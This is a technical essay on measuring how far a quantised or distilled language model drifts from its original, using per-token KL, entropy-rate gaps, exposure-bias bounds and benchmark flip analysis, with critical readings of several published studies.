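Small differences spread evenly over the text have a different effect. Suppose the KL between P and Q is 0.0001 nats at each of 4,096 tokens, and the log-ratios are independent. The total log-ratio is then roughly normal, and the total variation distance is about 0.35, not far below Pinsker's bound of 0.45. However, the event whose probability changes by 0.35 is "this response is more probable under P than under Q". That event depends on thousands of slight preferences in wording, which a statistical test could detect but a reader probably wouldn't notice.

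The limit on how much a behaviour can change is much tighter when the behaviour depends on only a few tokens. If the first ten tokens settle whether the model refuses, only the KL of those ten tokens matters. If each contributes 0.0001 nats, the total is 0.001 nats, and the refusal rate can change by at most √(0.001/2), or about 2.2 percentage points, however long the rest of the response is. An evaluator who keeps the KL for each position can calculate this limit.

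### The entropy of generated text

Some properties, such as the entropy rate, build up over the whole response. The entropy rate is the average uncertainty about the next token in text that the model itself generates. For an accurate language model, it should be close to the log loss, the average of −log Q on real text.

Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, derived a limit on the gap between them. Here P is the true distribution of text, Q is the language model, ε is an upper limit on the forward KL per token, and M is the vocabulary size:

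|log loss − entropy rate| ≤ √(2ε(T + 1)) · (log M + log(1/ε)/T)

Corollary 4.2 applies to a slightly altered model that generates a uniformly random sequence with probability ε and otherwise behaves like Q. This raises the limit on the per-token KL only to (1 + 1/T)·ε, but it gives every sequence a probability of at least ε/Mᵀ, so the negative log-probability of a sequence is at most T·log M + log(1/ε). Pinsker's inequality limits how much the average of a bounded quantity can differ between P and the altered model, and dividing by T gives the formula.

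With ε = 0.0001, T = 4,096 and the 151,936-token vocabulary from earlier, the bound on the gap is 10.8 nats per token. The highest possible entropy rate is log M, or 11.9 nats, so the bound rules out almost nothing. The constant can be halved because −log Q can't be negative, but 5.4 nats is still a large gap. The bound becomes vacuous when ε is of order 1/T, and Braverman and colleagues note that the worst case can't be improved.

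Suppose one in ten of Q's responses is gibberish made entirely of random tokens, and Q otherwise behaves exactly like P. Q gives every response at least 0.9 times its probability under P, so the forward KL is at most log(1/0.9) = 0.105 nats, whatever the length. Over 4,096 tokens, that is only 0.000026 nats per token, about the same as llama.cpp's figure for two 16-bit formats of one model. But Q's entropy rate is much higher than P's. If P's is 2 nats per token and that of random tokens is 11.9, Q's is about 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 11.9, or 3 nats.

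The reverse KL would be very large. If P gives random tokens an average log-probability of −15, the reverse KL is about 0.1 × 4,096 × (15 − 11.9), or more than 1,200 nats.

According to *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025), the entropy of an accurate model starts close to the log loss but can, in theory, deviate from it by as much as order √t at step t. This is only an upper bound, so a particular model may drift less, and its entropy may rise or fall. Braverman and colleagues found that entropy rose in the models they tested.

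### Errors that grow with the square of the length

Research on imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's actions, has produced a more pessimistic bound. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that small errors can compound until the total cost grows with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, the paper that introduced DAgger, restate the result:

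learner's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + T²·ε

Each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and ε is the learner's average error in situations that the *expert* reaches. The error must be a 0–1 loss, which counts each wrong action as 1, or an upper bound on one. The learner's chance of ever departing from the expert is at most T·ε, and after departing it may receive the maximum penalty at every remaining step, which adds at most T.

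The quadratic growth can occur. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a learner predicts each symbol of a sequence from the previous one. During generation it uses its own previous prediction, so one mistake makes all later symbols wrong until a second mistake cancels it. With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 symbols, their formula gives 4.7 expected mistakes, compared with 0.1 when the learner always receives the correct previous symbol. If the expert could soon recover from any mistake, the added loss would be at most u·T·ε, where u is the most that one mistake can add. But ε must then be the error rate in situations that the *learner* reaches.

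Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) applied this theory to language models in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*. Exposure bias is the mismatch between training, where a model continues supplied text, and use, where it continues its own. They used the forward per-token KL as the loss and totaled it over text that the model generates, which is the crossed pairing of forward KL with Q's text. They state that this total lies between T·ε and T²·ε, where ε is the average per-token KL on P's text, assuming that the loss is an upper bound on a 0–1 loss.

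KL doesn't generally satisfy that assumption. If P gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each and Q gives them 0.51 and 0.49, tokens sampled from the two models must differ at least 1% of the time, but the KL is only 0.0002 nats. The upper limit also requires a bounded loss at each step, and KL has no maximum.

The earlier examples show that both limits can fail. In the loop example, T·ε is 0.98 nats, T²·ε is 98, and the score on Q's text is 46.4, which is within the range. If Q's probability of leaving a loop drops from 0.01 to one in a billion, T²·ε rises to 114 nats, but the score on Q's text rises to about 354, well above the upper limit. The lower limit fails in the two-step yes-or-no example, where the total is 0.196 nats on P's text and 0.150 on Q's. So T²·ε is a valid worst case for bounded errors, but we can't use it to convert one KL score into another. Arora and colleagues observed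 near-quadratic growth in an experiment with GPT-2, but that result doesn't establish a general law.

### Training that avoids the growth

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that quadratic growth isn't inevitable when a learner trains with log loss, as language models do. Minimising log loss on complete sequences amounts to fitting the distribution over whole sequences. With n sequences from the expert and a finite set Π of candidate models, the fitted model satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

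H² ≤ 2·log(|Π|/δ)/n

Here H² is the squared Hellinger distance, the sum of (√P(y) − √Q(y))² over all sequences y. The length T doesn't appear on the right-hand side. If the total reward for a sequence is between 0 and R and the expert is deterministic, the learner's expected reward is at most 4R·H² below the expert's.

The proof for deterministic experts compares whole trajectories. Until they first disagree, the learner and the expert see the same contexts. The chance that they ever disagree is therefore the same whichever of them is acting, so moving from the expert's contexts to the learner's does not weaken the guarantee.

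The result has several conditions:

- The candidate set must contain a model that matches the expert exactly, a condition called realizability.
- The complexity of the candidate set, log|Π|, must not grow with length. This is plausible if the model uses the same parameters at every position, as a transformer does.
- The total reward must stay within a fixed range. If every step can earn up to 1, then R = T and the guaranteed loss grows linearly with length for a deterministic expert.

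Language models usually sample their output, so the results for random experts are more relevant. For these experts, the bound on the loss shrinks as 1/√n instead of 1/n. The bound still doesn't depend on sequence length if R is fixed, but if every step can earn up to 1, the number of training sequences needed for a given accuracy can grow as T². Foster and colleagues prove that no learning method can avoid this in the worst case, even if the learner can consult the expert during training.

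The theorem is consistent with the older bound, which holds the per-step error ε fixed as T grows. If the divergence over whole sequences stays constant instead, its average per token falls as 1/T. This doesn't help an evaluator who has already measured e, because the sequence-level KL is still e·T. The theorem also doesn't cover a quantised model, because such a model isn't produced by log-loss training on P's responses.

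Foster and colleagues ran experiments in which the learners had the same architecture as the expert, to satisfy realizability. With total reward scaled to a fixed range, longer episodes didn't noticeably hurt performance in a simulated walking task or an Atari game. In a small language task, where the model had to close open brackets in the correct order, performance worsened with length. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task becoming more complex, since the expert's network also needed larger weights for longer sequences.

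Realizability often fails in practice, for example when a small student model learns from a larger teacher. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) constructed problems in which some candidate model has a squared Hellinger distance of at most ε² from the source, but log-loss training chooses one whose squared distance is of order ε²·T, capped at a constant. They also proved that every objective that sums per-token losses has this weakness in the worst case. A method that compares whole sequences avoids it in theory but requires an impractical amount of computation. So when a student is too small to match its teacher, its distance from the teacher can grow with sequence length even with unlimited training data.

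### Bounds for reinforcement learning

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) calculated the values of such bounds at realistic sequence lengths in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, one version of a model often generates the responses while a slightly different version is trained on them. The training software uses these responses to predict how much an update will improve the average reward, and the bounds are upper limits on the error in that prediction.

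The example is a 4,096-token response with one reward between 0 and 1 for the whole response. The per-token KL is at most 0.0001 nats in every context, and the sequence-level KL is 0.01 nats. The second column of results assumes that the evaluator also knows the total variation distance, which is at most 0.005 at each token and 0.05 for the whole response.

| Bound | Growth with length | From KL alone | With total variation distance |
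|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | T² | 1,677 | 839 |
| Pinsker-marginal | T^1.5 | 35.0 | 24.7 |
| Mixed | T | 8.2 | 4.1 |

The classical bound is T(T − 1)·δ, where δ is the largest per-token KL. The mixed bound is 2T·√(δ·K), where K is the sequence-level KL. It is much smaller because it takes into account that the models are nearly identical in most contexts. Even so, all the bounds exceed the maximum reward of 1, and none can be used to confirm that an update is an improvement unless the predicted gain is several times the whole range of the reward. To bring the KL-only mixed bound down to 1 with the same K, δ would have to be about 0.0000015 nats.

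Li, Liu and colleagues describe their guarantees as "non-vacuous" in the first version of the paper. In the 2026 conference abstract, they claim only that their method "reduces the vacuity of traditional bounds", which fits the numbers better.

The bound of 8.2 limits the error of a prediction that adds up corrections at thousands of positions, not the change in average reward. Pinsker's inequality limits the change in average reward to √(0.01/2), or about 0.07. Someone comparing two finished models needs only this second limit.

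### A small average with a large maximum

All the bounds in the table depend on the largest per-token KL in any context. Li, Liu and colleagues prove in Proposition 3.9 that the sequence-level KL does not bound this maximum. Suppose P reaches one context with probability p, the KL there is 1 nat, and the models agree everywhere else. The sequence-level KL is then p nats, which approaches zero as p does, while the maximum stays at 1 nat.

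A KL of 1 nat is a large difference. If P gives two answers equal probability, Q could choose one of them 96.5% of the time. If p is one in a million and responses are 4,096 tokens long, the score would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats per token.

The small score is correct for the stated prompts. Q also reaches the context only once in a million responses, so its overall behaviour hardly changes. But the score does not cover prompts that make the context more common. If a new group of users sends prompts that lead there 10% of the time, the sequence-level KL rises from 0.000001 to 0.1 nats without any change to either model.

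Sampling can't establish the maximum either, so an alarm for high per-token KL can miss such a context. The method in *Trust Region Masking* has the same limitation. It excludes responses that contain a token whose KL exceeds a threshold, but its guarantee also requires the KL to stay below that threshold in every context the model could reach.

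## Checking drift in text the model generates itself

The bounds in the previous section describe worst cases. To check whether a particular changed model drifts further in its own text, an evaluator can score both models on responses from P and on responses from Q, then compare the results position by position.

### Two curves by position

The procedure has four steps:

1. Sample one response to each prompt from P and one from Q, with the same decoding rule and length limit.
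2. Run both models over all the responses under teacher forcing and compute the exact per-token KL at every position, always in the same direction.
3. At each position, average the KL over P's responses and, separately, over Q's.
4. Plot the two averages against position.

At the first position the context is just the prompt, so both curves must start at the same value. If they don't, the set-up has a fault, such as a different chat template for one set of responses. Any later gap comes from the contexts, since both curves use the same models and formula. The direction has to stay fixed because subtracting one matched score from the other would mix the effect of the contexts with that of the direction.

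In the earlier loop example, where Q enters loops more often than P and rarely leaves them, the forward KL per token looks like this:

| Step | On P's text (nats) | On Q's text (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0095 | 0.0095 |
| 10 | 0.0098 | 0.143 |
| 50 | 0.0098 | 0.514 |
| 100 | 0.0098 | 0.703 |

By step 100, the disagreement is about 70 times as large on Q's text as on P's. The curve on P's text is almost perfectly flat, so an evaluator who saw only that curve would conclude that the disagreement doesn't grow with length.

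When responses differ in length and the average at each position covers only those still running, the curve can move because the mix of responses changes. In the earlier mixture of 10-token and 1,000-token responses, it drops from 0.055 to 0.01 nats after token 10, even if the KL is constant within every response. Counting finished responses as zero keeps the sample fixed and makes the curve add up to the summed score, but the curve then falls towards zero as responses end. It helps to plot the number of running responses underneath.

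The curves are noisy because each response contributes only one token per position. Averaging over blocks of positions makes them easier to read. The evaluator can calculate the standard error of the gap from the differences between the two responses to each prompt. A second set of responses from P serves as a control, because any gap between the two P curves is due to chance.

The KL curve on Q's text can be low even when the text is bad. If Q falls into a repetitive loop that P would also continue, both models give the next token a probability near 1, so the KL is close to zero. Reading some of the responses is the easiest way to catch this.

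### Excess accumulated error

Arora and colleagues reduce the gap between the two curves to one number, the excess accumulated error. In the notation used here, with D(c) for the forward KL in context c:

R(l) = Σₜ E[ D(cₜ) ], for t = 1 to l, with each context cₜ drawn from Q

ε(l) = (1/l) · Σₜ E[ D(cₜ) ], for t = 1 to l, with each context cₜ drawn from P

excess(l) = ( R(l) − l·ε(l) ) / ( l·ε(l) ) × 100%

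l·ε(l) is the forward sequence-level KL over the first l tokens. R(l), which the paper calls the regret, is a crossed score and not a sequence-level KL, so the excess is a diagnostic for the effect of the contexts, not a distance between the models.

In the loop example the excess is about 700% after 10 steps, 3,000% after 50 and 4,600% after 100. The excess can also be negative, although Arora and colleagues treat zero, the value for a model whose errors don't accumulate, as the minimum. In the two-step yes-or-no example it is −23.5%, because the models differ most after "no" and Q generates "no" less often than P does.

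The percentage excess also doesn't show how large either average is. Suppose a model has a mean KL of 0.1 nats per token on P's text and 0.26 on its own, an excess of 160%. If further training raises the KL on P's text to 0.2 and leaves the other average unchanged, the excess falls to 30%, although the model has become worse on P's text and no better on its own. Reports of the excess should therefore include both averages.

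### Entropy in 2019

Braverman and colleagues made the first of these measurements on large language models, without needing a second model. They compared a model's log loss on human text with the entropy rate of the text it generated. They reported both as perplexities, which are exponentials of the per-token averages in nats. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

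GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7 on test text and 61.2 on its own generations, a gap of 0.95 nats per token. Three other models also had higher perplexity on their own generations. The smallest gap was 0.21 nats, for another transformer whose perplexity rose from 28.1 to 34.7. Braverman and colleagues plotted entropy by position in the generated text. It started near the log loss and rose quickly with length, whereas it would have stayed flat for a perfectly calibrated model.

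An evaluator can adapt this test to check for drift by using text from P instead of human text. If Q is identical to P, Q's log loss on P's text equals Q's entropy on its own text at every position. In the yes-or-no example, the log loss at the first token is 0.470 nats and the entropy is 0.056 nats, which correctly shows that Q has become overconfident. The test is convenient because it doesn't require P's probabilities.

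A gap between the two numbers is evidence of drift, but they can match even when the models differ, so a match is only weak evidence against drift. For example, if Q gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, its log loss and its entropy are both 0.69 nats, whatever probabilities P gives those tokens.

### Accumulated error in GPT-2

Arora and colleagues measured the excess error of the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters. They took the first 50 tokens of 20,000 Wikipedia passages as prompts and let the model complete them to a maximum length of 512 tokens. The formula requires a reference model, which they call the oracle, to supply the correct next-token distribution. Their oracle was a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on the same collection of Wikipedia articles.

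They repeated the measurement with several decoding rules and also recorded how often sequences of four tokens recurred in each completion:

| Decoding rule | Excess error | Four-token repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search (5 beams) | 69.7% | 0.81 |
| Greedy | 61.0% | 0.90 |
| Top-p, p = 0.94 | 48.7% | 0.22 |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 39.4% | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 100 | 35.4% | 0.17 |
| Sampling, temperature 1.2 | 24.8% | 0.16 |

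Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, beam search looks for a highly probable sequence, and top-k sampling draws from the k most probable tokens. Human text had a repetition score of 0.03. Decoding rules with more excess error also produced more repetition, except that greedy decoding and beam search rank in opposite order on the two measures.

The error curve has the near-quadratic shape mentioned earlier because the excess grew almost linearly, but the amount of excess was modest. An excess of 61% makes the total error 1.61 times what it would be without accumulation. In the worst case the theory allows, the factor would be about 500 at this length.

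They also tested whether perplexity reveals the problem. Log-perplexity on held-out text had a correlation of 0.9997 with the per-step error ε(l), but only 0.40 with the regret per token, R(l)/l. The high correlation is nearly guaranteed, because log-perplexity on text from the reference distribution is the per-step KL plus the entropy of the text itself. The low correlation is more informative. It shows that GPT-2's perplexity doesn't track how its error grows with length, but because the experiment compared cut-off lengths for a single model, it doesn't establish that perplexity fails to rank models by the quality of what they generate.

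**The decoding rule.** Of the six rows in the table, only sampling at temperature 1 produces text from the distribution that the formula scores. The other figures combine the changed model's own drift with the decoding rule's tendency to produce certain contexts. Per-step error, ε(l), covers only contexts from the reference distribution, so the fact that it is the same for every decoding rule doesn't show that modelling and training are not responsible for the degenerate text, as Arora and colleagues conclude. The model's bad predictions in a repetitive context are also a product of its training, and the decoding rule only changes how often the model gets into such contexts. To isolate drift under greedy decoding, an evaluator should compare Q's greedy text with P's, which may also loop.

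A lower excess also doesn't always mean better text. Raising the temperature to 1.2 gave the lowest excess and the least repetition, but the quality measures covered only repetition and vocabulary, not factual accuracy. One fluent completion at that temperature describes General Grant under arrest at the "Battle of Camp Amish".

The oracle, a fine-tuned GPT-2, stands in for the true distribution of Wikipedia text, but it is least reliable on repetitive text, where the measurement matters most. No Wikipedia editor has continued a passage that contains the same sentence about a blockade four times, so there is no true distribution to approximate. The regret is too low if the oracle still tends to continue loops as GPT-2 does, because the two models then make similar predictions, and too high if fine-tuning has made the oracle's predictions erratic in such contexts. The prompts also came from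 the training portion of the Wikipedia collection, so the oracle had probably already seen these passages.

This objection is much weaker when the goal is to measure drift. Drift is how far Q has moved from P, so P's predictions in a strange context are the correct reference by definition, even if they are bad predictions.

### Recovery from mistakes

Before this experiment, researchers disagreed about whether errors accumulate. According to Arora and colleagues, two 2019 studies confirmed that exposure bias harms generation, while He and colleagues found in the same year that language models have a "self-recovering ability" that cancels its effect. Arora and colleagues object that all three studies defined exposure bias informally, and they replace that definition with a formula.

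The earlier variant of the loop example, in which Q leaves loops as quickly as P does, shows what recovery would look like in these measurements. The forward KL inside a loop is zero because both models have the same next-token distribution there. Over 100 steps, the forward score is 0.949 nats on P's text and 0.931 on Q's, so the excess is −2%.

An excess near zero therefore means that the disagreement doesn't grow in the contexts Q reaches. Q's text may still differ from P's, as in this example, where Q enters loops a hundred times as often as P. Both sides of the dispute could be right, since a model can make more mistakes than the reference and still recover from each one quickly.

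An evaluator can look for recovery by aligning Q's responses at the first token to which P gave a very low probability. If the per-token KL rises there and returns to its earlier level within a few dozen tokens, that counts as recovery here. If it stays high, the mistake has moved the text into contexts where the models keep disagreeing. Averaging by position from the start of the response blurs these changes in KL, because the first mistake comes at a different place in each response.

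### Larger models and instruction tuning

GPT-2 is small and old, so it was unclear whether these findings applied to larger models. In 2025, *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* repeated the entropy comparison on four model families, ranging from about 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model continued 5,000 examples each of Wikipedia articles, short stories and solutions to programming problems. For each example, the model received 128 tokens of human text and generated up to 1,024 more.

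The log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly with position, but the entropy on the models' own text rose, as it had in 2019. The study summarises the effect of model size with a scaling exponent, the slope of the logarithm of the gap against the logarithm of model size. The exponent was about −0.05 for the two prose datasets and −0.3 for code. With a model ten times as large, the gap would be only about 11% smaller on prose but half as large on code.

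The exponents behind these averages differed between older and newer models. For the older families, Llama 2 and Pythia, they were about 0 for prose and −0.2 for code. For Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, they were about −0.13 for prose and −0.35 for code. The study suggests that newer training data may explain the improvement, but most of the developers haven't published enough detail to check this.

It also offers a simple theory of the slow progress, in which a model goes wrong whenever it generates a token that it saw exactly once in training. If the frequency of the i-th most common token is proportional to 1/i^α, the probability of generating such a token after training on m tokens is proportional to m^(1/α − 1). For the code dataset, α is 1.5, so the exponent is −0.33. For prose, α is close to 1 and the exponent is close to 0, because new rare tokens keep appearing as the training set grows. The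 predictions are close to the measured values, but with only three datasets the agreement could be partly luck.

These gaps are measured against human text. Between two versions of a model, a rise in Q's entropy counts as drift only if P's entropy doesn't rise in the same way. A quantised model can have the same entropy problem as its original without having drifted from it, so the plot should also include P's entropy on its own text.

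Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, instead lowered the entropy and raised the log loss on human text. The largest tuned models ended up with too little entropy rather than too much. Larger models tended to change more, though not in every family. Lowering the temperature to between 0.8 and 0.95 also reduced the entropy and raised the log loss.

This shows a weakness in using the entropy gap to measure drift. The log loss on human text equals the entropy of that text plus the forward KL from the human distribution to the model, so a higher log loss means a larger KL. A lower temperature can therefore close the gap completely while moving the model further from the human distribution. The same can happen between P and Q. An evaluator who sees the gap shrink should check whether the log loss has risen.

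### Distilled models

Distillation doesn't need an approximate oracle because the reference is a real model, the teacher. Two studies from 2026 use the excess accumulated error with the teacher as the reference.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Token Alignment*, distilled models that answer questions about images, with teachers of 7 to 8 billion parameters and students of 1 to 2 billion. For students trained by ordinary fine-tuning or standard distillation, the excess rose quickly at the start of the response and then levelled off at about 30%, so the student's KL stayed about 1.3 times as high on its own text as on the reference text. Unlike the steady growth in the GPT-2 experiment, this plateau is what one would expect if students partly recover from their mistakes.

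The paper's own method kept the excess between −10% and 10%. The excess was negative early in the response, where the student matched the teacher more closely on text it generated itself than on the reference text. At each position in a stored response, the student samples four possible next tokens, and training matches its predictions after each one to the teacher's. The student therefore learns what the teacher would predict one step after leaving the stored text.

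That result is somewhat expected, because the training loss is itself a forward KL in contexts that end with a token from the student, which is very close to what the excess measures. Benchmarks provide more independent support. Adding this component alone raised a small student's average score from 64.3 to 66.4. Full training, including a separate component for images, took 509 hours, compared with 355 for standard distillation and 962 for GKD, a method that trains on complete responses from the student.

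*DISTILLLENS* (Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues, 2026) distills a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters into one with 120 million, training the student to match predictions read from the teacher's intermediate layers as well as its final one. The paper plots the excess against response length and finds it significantly lower than with standard distillation, even though the student never trained on its own text. The student's average overlap with reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 21.12, compared with 17.56 for distillation on the final layer alone and 23.52 for the teacher.

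Dhakal and colleagues attribute part of this improvement to the lower exposure bias. The experiment can't separate that from the simpler explanation that matching more layers made the student a better copy of the teacher in every context. Reporting each method's KL on teacher text and on student text would help to distinguish the two.

### Protein models

Protein language models generate amino acid sequences instead of words. *Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models* measured the forward KL at each position between four of these models and their 4-bit versions, using natural proteins from a public database. It also generated 750 new proteins per random seed with each version and compared the proteins' predicted properties.

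| Model | KL on natural proteins | Generated proteins after quantisation |
|---|---|---|
| ProLLaMA | Lowest, level throughout | Less similar to known proteins |
| ProGen2 | Low throughout | Nearly unchanged |
| ProtGPT2 | Rises moderately with position | Nearly unchanged |
| ProteinGLM | Highest; jumps after a few tokens, then falls | Less similar to known proteins |

The full and quantised versions of every model generated proteins with almost the same predicted structure, shape and disorder. They differed visibly only in homology, the estimated probability that a generated protein is related to a known one. Homology fell after quantisation for ProteinGLM, which had the highest KL, and also for ProLLaMA, which had the lowest. ProtGPT2's generations lost little quality even though its KL rose with position.

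The rising curve for ProtGPT2 shows that quantisation changes the model's predictions more when the context is longer, or in later parts of proteins. ProtGPT2 was also the model whose KL was highest where the full version was uncertain, so the curve might just follow that uncertainty along the sequence. The rise is not evidence that errors accumulate, because every context came from a natural protein and no mistake by the quantised model could affect a later prediction.

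ProLLaMA presents the opposite problem. The study suggests that even a small shift in token probabilities can change the overall profile of the generated proteins. That is possible, since small differences add up over hundreds of positions. But neither model generated the natural proteins used for the score, and the quantised model may reach contexts that don't occur in the database. Running the proteins that each version has already generated through both models could settle the matter with little extra work. This would give the two curves, and a gap for ProLLaMA would show that its low score on natural proteins missed some of the drift.

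### Do quantisation errors compound?

Helcig and colleagues claim that quantisation errors "do not compound over longer sequences". As evidence, they used Qwen3-8B to generate greedy responses of up to 512 tokens to 15 prompts, then fed these responses to a version of the model quantised to an average of 5.70 bits per parameter. The quantised model's most probable token differed from the one in the text at 124 of 6,531 positions (1.9%), and the mean position of these disagreements was 235.

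The mean position of the disagreements is 235, which is also what the published lengths and counts would give if the disagreements were spread evenly along each response. Other patterns could produce the same mean, but there is no sign that the quantised model disagrees more often towards the end of the original model's text.

This does not support the claim about compounding. Errors compound only when a model's earlier choices affect its later ones, which could not happen here because the quantised model always received the original model's tokens as context. Helcig and colleagues chose this design to separate the effect of quantisation at each position from the effect of earlier differences. In the loop example, the curve on P's text is just as flat.

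In the same data, the models disagreed once per 53 tokens on average, and at least once in each of the 15 responses. Under greedy decoding, both models have the same context until their first disagreement, so the quantised model would have produced a different response to every prompt. The experiment doesn't include the quantised model's own continuation after that point, so it can't measure compounding. Without that continuation, it is also hard to tell whether the disagreements were only "minor stylistic variations", as Helcig and colleagues describe them, because whether a different word changes the meaning can depend on how the model would have continued.

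Another experiment in the same paper provides better evidence, because the quantised models generated their own text. Helcig and colleagues gave the models 1,319 school mathematics problems, three times each, and counted the tokens they spent on reasoning before answering:

| Version | Mean reasoning tokens | Responses cut off at the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 2,051 | 40 of 3,957 |
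| 5.70 bits | 2,051 | 53 of 3,957 |
| 4.72 bits | 2,097 | 50 of 3,957 |
| Uniform 4 bits | 2,111 | 54 of 3,957 |

The 5.70-bit version's reasoning was as long as the original's on average, over responses several times longer than those in the teacher-forced test. The two smaller versions' reasoning was 2.2% and 2.9% longer. Repeated answers to the same problem varied in length by about 19%, but these small increases were still statistically clear because the versions were compared problem by problem. All three quantised versions hit the length limit slightly more often than the original, though the 5.70-bit version's difference of 13 responses could easily be chance.

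If errors in the 5.70-bit version compounded severely, we would expect its reasoning to be longer or more often truncated, so these results make severe compounding unlikely for problems of this kind. They don't rule out milder accumulation, because a response can drift in content and still have a normal length. Scoring both models on the 3,957 responses from the 5.70-bit version, and on the same number from the original, would test the claim directly. Generating the responses takes the most compute, and that is already done.

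## Judging whether a score signals changed behaviour

A teacher-forced score measures how far a model's predictions have moved, not how much worse it has become at its tasks. Nikolić and colleagues tested whether KL predicts task performance, using 28 quantised versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a general-purpose model, and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a coding model. They averaged each version's results on programming, instruction-following, tool-use and mathematics benchmarks into a composite score, then compared that score with the version's mean forward KL on Wikipedia text.

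### KL and benchmark results

The table gives rank correlations between KL and the composite score, with the number of versions in brackets. A correlation of −1 would mean that the version with the lower KL always had the higher score.

| Versions compared | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Devstral-Small-2-24B |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.72 (28) | −0.86 (41) |
| Close to the original | 0.00 (17) | −0.24 (16) |
| Further from the original | −0.80 (11) | −0.94 (25) |

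The strong overall correlation between KL and quality comes mainly from heavily compressed versions, which have high KL and clearly lower scores. KL had no detectable relationship with quality among the versions close to the original (KL up to 0.064 nats for Qwen and 0.027 for Devstral), which are the ones most people would be choosing between.

Nikolić and colleagues repeated the test with 14 variants of the metric, 13 of them on Devstral. They tried the median and the 99th percentile of KL, perplexity, agreement on the most probable token, longer contexts, and responses instead of Wikipedia articles. In the group close to the original, no variant had a correlation stronger than 0.25 in either direction. None of the variants used text that the quantised versions had generated, so a score on such text might still do better.

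The correlation of 0.00 is weaker evidence of no relationship than it appears. Nikolić and colleagues chose the cut-offs so that the correlation below them would not be statistically significant, which makes the argument partly circular. When they instead selected versions that kept at least 99% of the original's composite score, the correlations were −0.07 and −0.23. But selecting on the score also narrows its range, which weakens any correlation. The 95% intervals for the versions below the cut-offs run from −0.53 to 0.54 for Qwen and from −0.63 to 0.33 for Devstral, so a moderate negative correlation is still possible.

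The benchmarks may also be too noisy to rank these versions. Two publishers released Devstral versions in the same 6-bit format, with the same size and the same KL of 0.0027 nats. One scored 0.711 and the other 0.697. All 16 versions in the group scored between 0.690 and 0.711, so the gap between these two is two thirds of the range. If most of that gap is noise, no metric could correlate strongly with the scores.

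All four authors are affiliated with ByteShape, which publishes quantised models and made 10 of the 28 Qwen versions. One of these has the highest composite score of all, despite the second-highest KL in the group close to the original, so a finding that low KL doesn't imply better quality suits the company. Without ByteShape's two versions in that group, the correlation calculated from the published scores is about −0.28 instead of 0.00, which could easily be chance with 15 models. The correlation is −0.24 in the corresponding Devstral group, which contains no ByteShape models. The data are about as consistent with a weak relationship as with none.

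KL may be a weak predictor of which prompts a model will fail. Nikolić and colleagues calculated a separate KL for each prompt and response on a programming benchmark. For five Qwen versions, the typical KL was only 8–22% higher on failed prompts than on passed ones.

They also tried using KL to choose between two models. They paired one ByteShape version with each of five others and looked at the 163–190 prompts per pair that exactly one of the two models solved. The model with the lower KL on a prompt was the one that solved it only 42–49% of the time, slightly worse than chance. But the ByteShape version's average KL on Wikipedia was two to eight times that of the others, so choosing the model with the lower KL probably meant choosing the other model on most prompts. The result may mainly show that the ByteShape version solved slightly more of these prompts.

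### The number of changed answers and their direction

To explain these results, Nikolić and colleagues split the change in a benchmark score into two parts. Let N be the number of prompts, V the number that exactly one of the two models answers correctly, and f the share of those V prompts that the changed model gets right. Then

change in score = V · (2f − 1) / N

The formula follows from counting. The changed model gains f·V correct answers and loses (1 − f)·V. Suppose the original model answers 700 of 1,000 prompts correctly:

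| Version | Changed answers (V) | Share that are improvements (f) | Gained | Lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.30 | 6 | 14 | 69.2% |
| B | 100 | 0.50 | 50 | 50 | 70.0% |
| C | 100 | 0.56 | 56 | 44 | 71.2% |
| D | 100 | 0.40 | 40 | 60 | 68.0% |

Version A is the most faithful to the original and would probably have the lowest KL, but B and C score higher. V limits how far the score can move, so with 20 changed answers it can't rise or fall by more than 2 percentage points. Within that limit, the change in score depends on f.

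KL mostly tracks the number of changed answers. Among the versions close to the original, its rank correlation with that number was 0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral. Its correlation with the share of changes that were improvements was −0.14 for Qwen and −0.41 for Devstral, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. Across all versions, the correlation with the share of improvements was −0.70 and −0.86. Heavy quantisation therefore changes more answers and makes a larger share of the changes harmful, which is why KL is useful for detecting serious damage.

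The split also helps to judge whether a change in score is real. If each of V changed answers is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the difference between gains and losses has a standard deviation of √V. With 100 changed answers, the standard deviation is 10 answers, or 1 percentage point in the example. C's gain of 1.2 points could easily be luck, while D's loss of 2 points is borderline.

### Why accuracy can stay level

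The analysis of changed answers builds on *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024), which compared six quantisation schemes on seven benchmarks. Accuracy usually changed by no more than 2 percentage points, while up to 13.6% of answers switched between correct and incorrect ("flips"). On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the rank correlation between KL and the number of flips was 0.981.

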